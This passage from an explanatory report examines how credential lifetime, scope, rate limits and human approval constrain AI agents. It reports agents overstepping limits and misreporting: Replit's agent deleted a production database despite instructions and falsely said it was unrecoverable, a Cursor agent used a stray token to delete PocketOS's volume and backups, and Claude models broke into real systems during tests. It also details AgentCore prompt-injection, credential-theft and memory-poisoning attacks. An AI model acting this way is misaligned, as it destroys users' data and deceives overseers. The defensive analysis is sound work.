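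Most of the certificates in the table authenticated machines or devices to each other. The CA/Browser Forum's limits cover only certificates for servers on the public internet, so the owners of these internal certificates could choose long lifetimes. The Chromecast case shows why that is dangerous. By the time a ten-year certificate expires, many of the people who set it up have moved on, and nobody has practised replacing it. Agents' credentials are also mostly internal, so their owners have to impose short lifetimes and regular renewal themselves.

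An expired certificate can also disable a safeguard without stopping anything else. In 2017, intruders spent 76 days in the systems of the credit-reporting company Equifax and stole data on about 147 million people. A device meant to inspect encrypted traffic for signs of intrusion was letting it through unchecked because the device's certificate had expired. A US congressional committee said this had gone on for 19 months, while the Government Accountability Office said the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. When staff finally replaced it, they noticed suspicious traffic almost at once.

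O2's failure was obvious within minutes because phones stopped working. Equifax's device failed open, meaning it let traffic through when it could no longer check it. An agent's monitor could fail the same way if the token it uses to read the agent's logs expires. The operator should therefore set the system to pause the agent, or at least raise an alarm, when the monitor loses access.

### When the issuer goes down

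Automated renewal fails when the service that issues the credentials isn't working. On 14 December 2020, Google's central identity system stopped issuing credentials for user accounts for 47 minutes because an automated quota system had wrongly recorded its usage as zero and cut its capacity. Gmail, YouTube and other services failed for people who were logged in, because Google also couldn't look up their accounts. In October 2025, a database failure at Amazon caused errors in the service that issues temporary AWS credentials in the Northern Virginia region.

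Microsoft had a much longer authentication failure in 2026. It began at 15:08 UTC on 31 August, according to a status message reproduced in IsDown (2026). Services fully recovered almost 67 hours later, at 10:00 UTC on 3 September, according to Suped, an email software vendor. Email delivery and search had largely recovered by 1 September. The affected services included Exchange Online, Teams, OneDrive, SharePoint and Copilot (Inside IT, *Weltweite Störung bei Microsoft-Diensten*, 2026).

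Microsoft attributed the outage to an authentication configuration that several internal services shared. A customer received an error message about an expired internal certificate, and Born's Tech and Windows World blamed a forgotten renewal in the headline of *EX1464935* (2026). Suped notes that Microsoft's public summary doesn't name an expired certificate as the cause. Whatever the cause, a fault in one shared component disrupted many products at once.

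The effect of an issuer outage on running agents depends on how long their tokens last and how early they renew them. Let *L* be the lifetime, *r* the time after which an agent renews, and *H* the length of the outage. When the outage begins, each agent's token has between *L* − *r* and *L* left. If renewals are evenly spread and other services still accept existing tokens, the share of agents that lose access before the issuer recovers is

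(*H* − (*L* − *r*)) / *r*,

or zero if this is negative and 100% if it is above one. No agent fails in an outage shorter than *L* − *r*, and every agent fails in one longer than *L*. For an outage of 47 minutes, the result is:

| Lifetime | Renewed after | Agents that lose access |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 100% |
| 1 hour | 40 minutes | 68% |
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | None |
| 12 hours | 8 hours | None |

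A 15-minute token limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy, but it also leaves the operator at most 15 minutes to restore a failed issuer before the token expires. Renewing a longer-lived token early partly resolves this conflict. An agent that renews its one-hour token every 10 minutes instead of every 40 can keep working for at least 50 minutes after the issuer fails, rather than 20. However, it makes four times as many renewals, and a stolen copy of its current token would work for 55 minutes on average instead of 40.

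Early renewal doesn't help agents that start a new task during an issuer outage, because just-in-time issuance requires a working issuer. It also doesn't help when services check each token with the issuer, because those checks fail immediately. After the outage, programs should wait a random time before they retry, or their simultaneous requests may overload the issuer again. Operators also need an emergency credential that works without the issuer, so they can repair it. This credential has to be long-lived, so they should keep it offline where no agent can reach it, and raise an alarm whenever anyone uses it.

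Issuers can also fail by losing control of their signing keys. The Hacker News' *Eight eMudhra CA Keys Compromised, Triggering Emergency Fixes Across Browsers and Software* (2026) reports that browsers blocked keys belonging to the issuer eMudhra in October, although Google found no fraudulent certificates in the public logs. A website whose certificate depends on a blocked key needs a new one from another issuer, even if the current certificate hasn't expired. Websites have many issuers to choose from, but AWS accepts temporary credentials only from AWS, so an agent that uses AWS can't switch to another issuer.

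### The dispute over scheduled rotation

Many systems still accept only long-lived keys, which are traditionally replaced on a schedule, such as every 90 days. Clutch Security experimented with hourly rotation and concluded that scheduled replacement solves nothing. GitGuardian found that teams leave even leaked keys in place for fear of an outage, which suggests that replacing keys can also be disruptive.

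The history of passwords seems to support the critics. Companies used to make employees choose a new password every few months. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advised against this in 2017, and its 2025 guidelines forbid it unless there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.

Much of the evidence came from a study by Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), which used the password histories of old accounts at a university that had required regular changes. People tended to alter their previous password predictably, for example by increasing a number at the end. The researchers estimated that an attacker who knew an old password, and had a stolen file of scrambled passwords to test guesses against, could work out the new one within seconds for 41% of accounts. For 17% of accounts, about five guesses at the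 login page would be enough.

This reasoning doesn't apply to random keys. A program generates each key independently, so the old key gives no clue to the new one, and nobody has to remember a key or choose a weak one to make it memorable. Keys also end up in more places than passwords normally do, including code repositories, build logs and backups. Cancelling the old key after replacing it makes every forgotten copy useless.

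One objection to password changes does apply to key rotation. An intruder who uses a key before it is replaced may create another way in, which rotation won't remove. This is the strongest part of Clutch's case against rotation. Rotation still limits how long a stolen key works, which Clutch didn't report.

GitGuardian's finding can also be read as an argument for rotation. Teams fear that replacing a key will cause an outage because they don't know which programs use it, and they are unlikely to find out if they never replace it. A team that replaces its keys every month discovers forgotten programs during a planned replacement, which it can undo, and is better prepared when a key leaks.

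AWS allows each user two access keys at once, which makes it possible to rotate without an outage:

1. Create the second key and give it to every program known to use the first.
2. Check AWS's record of when someone last used the first key. If it is still in use, find the program responsible.
3. Disable the first key without deleting it. If something breaks, enable it again.
4. Delete the first key after a few quiet days.

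This overlap is suitable only for routine rotation. After a theft, leaving the old key active could let the intruder copy the new one, as may have happened to Aqua Security.

Scheduled rotation is worth doing for keys that an organisation can't yet replace with temporary credentials, such as the app key that a broker uses to request GitHub tokens. For an agent's own access, a new credential for each task is better because it expires without anyone having to find the programs that use it, and no other program stops working when it does.

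## What can an agent do wrong while its credential is valid?

A thief can't use a credential issued for one task after it expires, but an agent that holds it legitimately can misuse it as soon as it is issued and can also request the next one. Expiry therefore does little to limit the harm a mistaken, misaligned or hijacked agent can do, and that harm depends mostly on other limits.

### Nine thousand calls in fifteen minutes

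An agent that makes ten calls a second can make 9,000 before a 15-minute token expires. A person who takes ten seconds over each action can complete 90 in that time. Ten calls a second is a cautious assumption, since AWS warns that agents can make thousands of calls in seconds.

Shorter tokens don't reduce the total if the agent can renew them. Let *r* be the calls per second, *L* the token's lifetime and *T* the length of the task. The agent uses *T*/*L* tokens, each good for *rL* calls, so it can make

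(*T*/*L*) × *rL* = *rT*

calls in all. The lifetime cancels out. In a six-hour task the agent can make 216,000 calls, whether it uses 24 tokens of 15 minutes or 72 of five.

A broker or the receiving service can limit the calls directly. A rate limit of one call every ten seconds allows the 15-minute token at most 90 calls, and a limit of 20 uses allows it 20. But the number of calls is a poor measure of harm, because some calls do much more than others. Amazon's storage service can delete up to 1,000 files in one request, so 90 calls could delete 90,000 files. A limit on files deleted or money refunded tracks harm more closely, but only the service, or a broker that reads each request, can count files or refunds.

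### Agents that deleted production data

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. The agent also wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

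Replit had given the agent access to the database, so a short-lived credential would not have prevented this if it lasted long enough for the agent to do its work. A narrower scope would have, because an agent that is still building an application can work on a copy of the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from production ones. Lemkin had given his instruction only in the conversation with the agent, so the database couldn't enforce it.

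PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database in April 2026. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate set-up for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single call, which Crane says took nine seconds. The call also deleted the volume's backups, and PocketOS had to restore a three-month-old copy.

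Railway has confirmed the deletion and says it has recovered all the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes the token as long-lived and valid for everything in the customer's account.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete volumes. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be limited at all. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, tied to one workspace or project, but admits that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane is still partly right, because those options limit where a token works, not which operations it allows. A token for managing the production site's domains would have to work in production, where it could presumably still delete the volume.

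A short lifetime would probably have prevented this deletion. If the token had expired an hour after Crane created it, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it. A rate limit would have made no difference, since the agent needed only one call.

Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its past behaviour is weak evidence of why it acted, but Crane's conclusion doesn't depend on that account. Crane concludes that rules in a prompt are only advice, so the token system and the service have to enforce the limits.

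Railway's dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, and Railway extended this to its API a week after the incident (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). That is still fairly short. PocketOS lost its data on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour period would have expired if nobody had noticed until Monday. An undo period also helps only if the agent's credential can't end it early or delete the backups separately. It can't recall an email or a copied file.

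In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that the tests were offline simulations. Anthropic found that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether the systems were real and had pursued the task recklessly. Tighter limits on the models' own credentials would have done little to prevent the break-ins, but blocking the test machines from the internet, as the testers had intended, would have prevented them.

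### Getting at an AgentCore agent's credentials

An attacker who hijacks an agent can misuse its credential through the agent or try to steal it. In September 2026, the security company BeyondTrust reported a way to steal credentials from AgentCore, Amazon's agent-hosting service. *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes a weakness in a function that installs software packages in the sandbox, the isolated environment where an agent runs code. The function didn't check package names strictly enough, so an attacker could hide a command in one. That command could read the temporary AWS credentials of the role attached to the sandbox.

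*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists three conditions for the attack. The attacker had to influence the package name, for example through a document the agent read. The customer had to be using a vulnerable version of Amazon's software and to have attached a role to the sandbox. The sandbox's isolation held, so the damage depended on the role's permissions. BeyondTrust also noted that the attacker's requests could look like the application's normal ones in AWS's logs, which would make timely revocation less likely.

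Amazon's original check was a list of forbidden characters, which AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) calls incomplete. Amazon replaced it with a stricter rule in April, but BeyondTrust's Sergio Garcia bypassed that too, and Amazon released a second fix in July. Lists of forbidden input can often be bypassed. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, which found that 69.0% to 98.6% of them could be bypassed, depending on the method.

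For customers who can't upgrade, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advises against passing untrusted or model-generated names to the function, and recommends strict checks for applications that must accept changing names. BeyondTrust's simplest advice is to attach no role when the code doesn't need AWS, so the sandbox has no AWS credential to steal.

Another security company, Zenity, published a broader attack on AgentCore in October. Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, reports that Zenity's researchers used an ordinary chat message to ask an agent to send its credentials to their server, and it did. The role AWS attached by default covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, so with one agent's credentials the researchers could read other agents' private conversations, call agents that were meant to be internal, and retrieve stored API keys.

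The attackers also added entries to other agents' long-term memory, telling those agents to fetch instructions from an outside address before every answer. The stolen credentials expired after some hours, but the false memories stayed. Only waiting for the credentials to expire would leave the attackers in control, so the operator has to clean up everything they could write to.

Zenity reported the problem in January. AWS told reporters that the research showed expected and documented behaviour, but it narrowed the default role sometime between late June and late September 2026. The role no longer allows an agent to call other agents or read their conversations. That restriction would have stopped most of the attack even with the same credential lifetime.

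### Eight minutes to an administrator's key

An intruder can also use one credential to get another with more access. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack that the security company Sysdig observed on 28 November 2025. The intruder took a long-lived AWS key from a public storage bucket and within eight minutes created a new key for an administrator.

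The stolen key had no administrator rights, but it allowed changes to a small program that did. The intruder rewrote the program to create the new key. Anyone choosing an agent's scope has to check for such indirect access, because permission to change a program can amount to permission to do whatever the program may do. This matters particularly for coding agents, whose job is to change programs.

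The intruder then used 19 identities in the account. They took over existing users by creating new keys for them, and added an administrator of their own. Brucato and Clark infer that the intruder used a language model, partly because the attack included references to AWS accounts outside the victim's organisation and to a code repository that doesn't exist. This evidence is circumstantial, but the eight-minute timing doesn't depend on whether the intruder used a language model.

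Other intruders have been about as fast. The one Unit 42 watched made more than 400 requests in seven minutes, and the Drift thief exported Cloudflare's support cases in about three minutes. CrowdStrike measures how long criminals take to move from the first machine they enter on a company's network to a second. The average fell from 48 minutes in 2024 to 29 in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. That measure isn't specific to cloud accounts, where an intruder may need only a few API calls.

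A one-hour token stolen at a random moment in its life would usually last long enough for an eight-minute attack, and a 15-minute token would last long enough about half the time. An intruder who creates a permanent key in that time keeps access after the token expires. In the Sysdig case, however, a temporary credential would probably have expired in the bucket before the intruder found it, which would have stopped the attack at the start.

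The intruder also ran commercial language models at the victim's expense and rented a machine that cost $32.77 an hour. A spending cap can limit such charges. On 1 December 2026, Amazon previewed Bedrock Gateway, which sets a dollar limit on model use for each user, group or role. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*, requests stop before they reach a model once the limit is used up, and teams can raise the limit. An agent's credential should therefore not include permission to raise it. A cap on model spending would not have stopped the intruder from renting the machine or stealing the data.

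| Case | Shorter lifetime | Narrower scope | Limit on calls or spending | Human approval | Recoverable deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No | Yes, access to a copy only | Unlikely | Yes, before deletion | Yes, Lemkin got the data back |
| PocketOS | Probably, if the token had expired after its first use | Yes, domains only | No, one call was enough | Yes, before deletion | Yes, Railway added it afterwards |
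| AgentCore sandbox | Little | Yes, or no role at all | Little | Perhaps, for package names | Only if the intruder deleted something |
| AgentCore default role | Little | Yes, one agent only | Could slow the copying of conversations | Yes, for stored keys | Only with saved copies of agents' memory |
| Sysdig intrusion | Probably, since the key was lying in a bucket | Yes, no right to change privileged programs | Would have cut the bill | Yes, for new administrator keys | No |

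### A credential for one exact call

The narrowest possible credential, such as He and Yu's signed contract for an infrastructure change, allows one call, once. Suppose the coding agent needs to delete a duplicate invoice, number 1041.

1. The agent submits the complete request: delete, table `invoices`, number 1041.
2. An approval service checks it, by rule or by asking a person. It computes a hash of the request, a short string that changes if any part of the request changes, and signs the hash together with an expiry time and a unique number.
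3. The agent sends the request and the signed approval to the broker, which recomputes the hash from the request it actually received. If the agent has changed 1041 to 1042, the hashes differ and the broker refuses.
4. The broker marks the unique number as used, then deletes the invoice.

An agent that makes ten calls a second could delete 9,000 invoices with an ordinary 15-minute deletion token. A single-use credential tied to one invoice lets it delete only that invoice, and a thief who copies the credential can at most delete the invoice before the agent does.

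The broker has to mark the number as used before it acts, in a record that all its servers share. Otherwise a repeated request could succeed at a second server, which is harmless for deleting an invoice but not for paying one. If the reply gets lost, the agent can't tell whether the deletion happened and may try again. The broker should then return the saved result for that number instead of repeating the action or sending a confusing refusal.

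A person can also approve exact arguments without understanding them. The volume in the PocketOS case had an identifier that began `3d2c42fb`, and a person asked to approve its deletion might have thought, like the agent, that it belonged to staging. The approval service has to look up the identifier without relying on the agent's description and show the person something like "production database, in use".

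A limit on each credential is also useless if the agent can get as many credentials as it asks for. With automatic approval, an agent could request 9,000 single-use credentials and delete 9,000 invoices. The approval service therefore needs to limit the total across credentials, for example to five deletions per task.

### Why people can't approve everything

If a person had to approve each of the 200 queries in a bug fix and took 15 seconds over each, the approvals would take 50 minutes, which the person could spend doing part of the work. Accuracy would also suffer, because few people keep reading carefully when harmful queries are rare. If one query in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer would see one about every five bug fixes.

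Rashidi's survey describes a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. The review found that developers routinely have to choose between giving agents unrestricted access to files and interrupting the work with constant requests for approval. It proposes instead a file system that holds an agent's changes until someone accepts them, and keeps earlier versions so that mistakes can be corrected. The survey also covers DeltaBox, a system that can save or restore an agent's working state in a few milliseconds.

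If an undo system is available, people need to approve only the actions that it can't reverse. A coding agent could then edit files and run tests freely, but would have to ask before it deleted a production volume or emailed customers. PocketOS's agent would have asked once in its whole session. But an undo system on the agent's machine covers only that machine, so a service such as Railway has to provide its own.

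The approval must also come through something the agent can't operate. One of Crane's suggestions is to require anyone deleting a volume to type its name. That stops a careless person but not an agent, which can look up the name and type it. Another of the suggestions, a prompt on the user's phone, is much better.

### Are short lifetimes a false comfort?

It is easy to argue from these cases that short credential lifetimes do little by themselves to limit the harm an agent can do. The Replit agent had proper access and needed very little time, and the Sysdig intruder needed eight minutes. AWS tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow, and the read-only credential in its sample code lasts an hour. A company that shortens its tokens from an hour to five minutes without changing their scope has hardly reduced what a hijacked agent can do in an afternoon.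 It may also feel less need to start narrowing the scopes, which takes much more work.

The same objection applies to giving each agent its own identity, which Amazon also previewed in December. Amazon says the aim is to give an agent no more access than the person it is working for. But many people can delete their company's database and rely on their judgment not to, so an agent with the same access could delete it too. KBY Technologies similarly points out that an agent running under a broad role can do everything the role allows, whatever its identity is called.

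The PocketOS and Sysdig cases are also the best argument for short lifetimes, because both began with a long-lived credential that its owner had left somewhere and forgotten. PocketOS's agent found the token as a thief would, though it wasn't a thief in the usual sense, and an expired token would have been useless to either. Rashidi's survey uses the term "lingering authority" for permission that remains valid after the part of a task that needed it has ended.

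Railway now points customers to an MCP server that uses short-lived tokens, limited to the projects the user selects, and leaves none on disk. This setup would have removed the token that caused the trouble in April. An agent can still misuse any tool that changes something, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's predefined tools make it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

Short lifetimes also let the broker refuse a renewal, for instance because a monitor has raised an alarm or the agent has used up its allowance. After a refusal, an agent that makes ten calls a second can make at most 3,000 more calls with a five-minute token, 9,000 with a 15-minute one and 36,000 with a one-hour one, even if nobody can revoke the token. With a 90-day key, it could make nearly 78 million.

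The broker has to decide each time whether to renew the token. If it renews every token automatically, the six-hour agent can still make all 216,000 calls, and the short lifetime only adds renewals. Automatic renewal is reasonable for reading crash logs, where a mistake does little harm. For deleting data or paying invoices, the broker should not renew tokens at all and should require the agent to submit each request separately.
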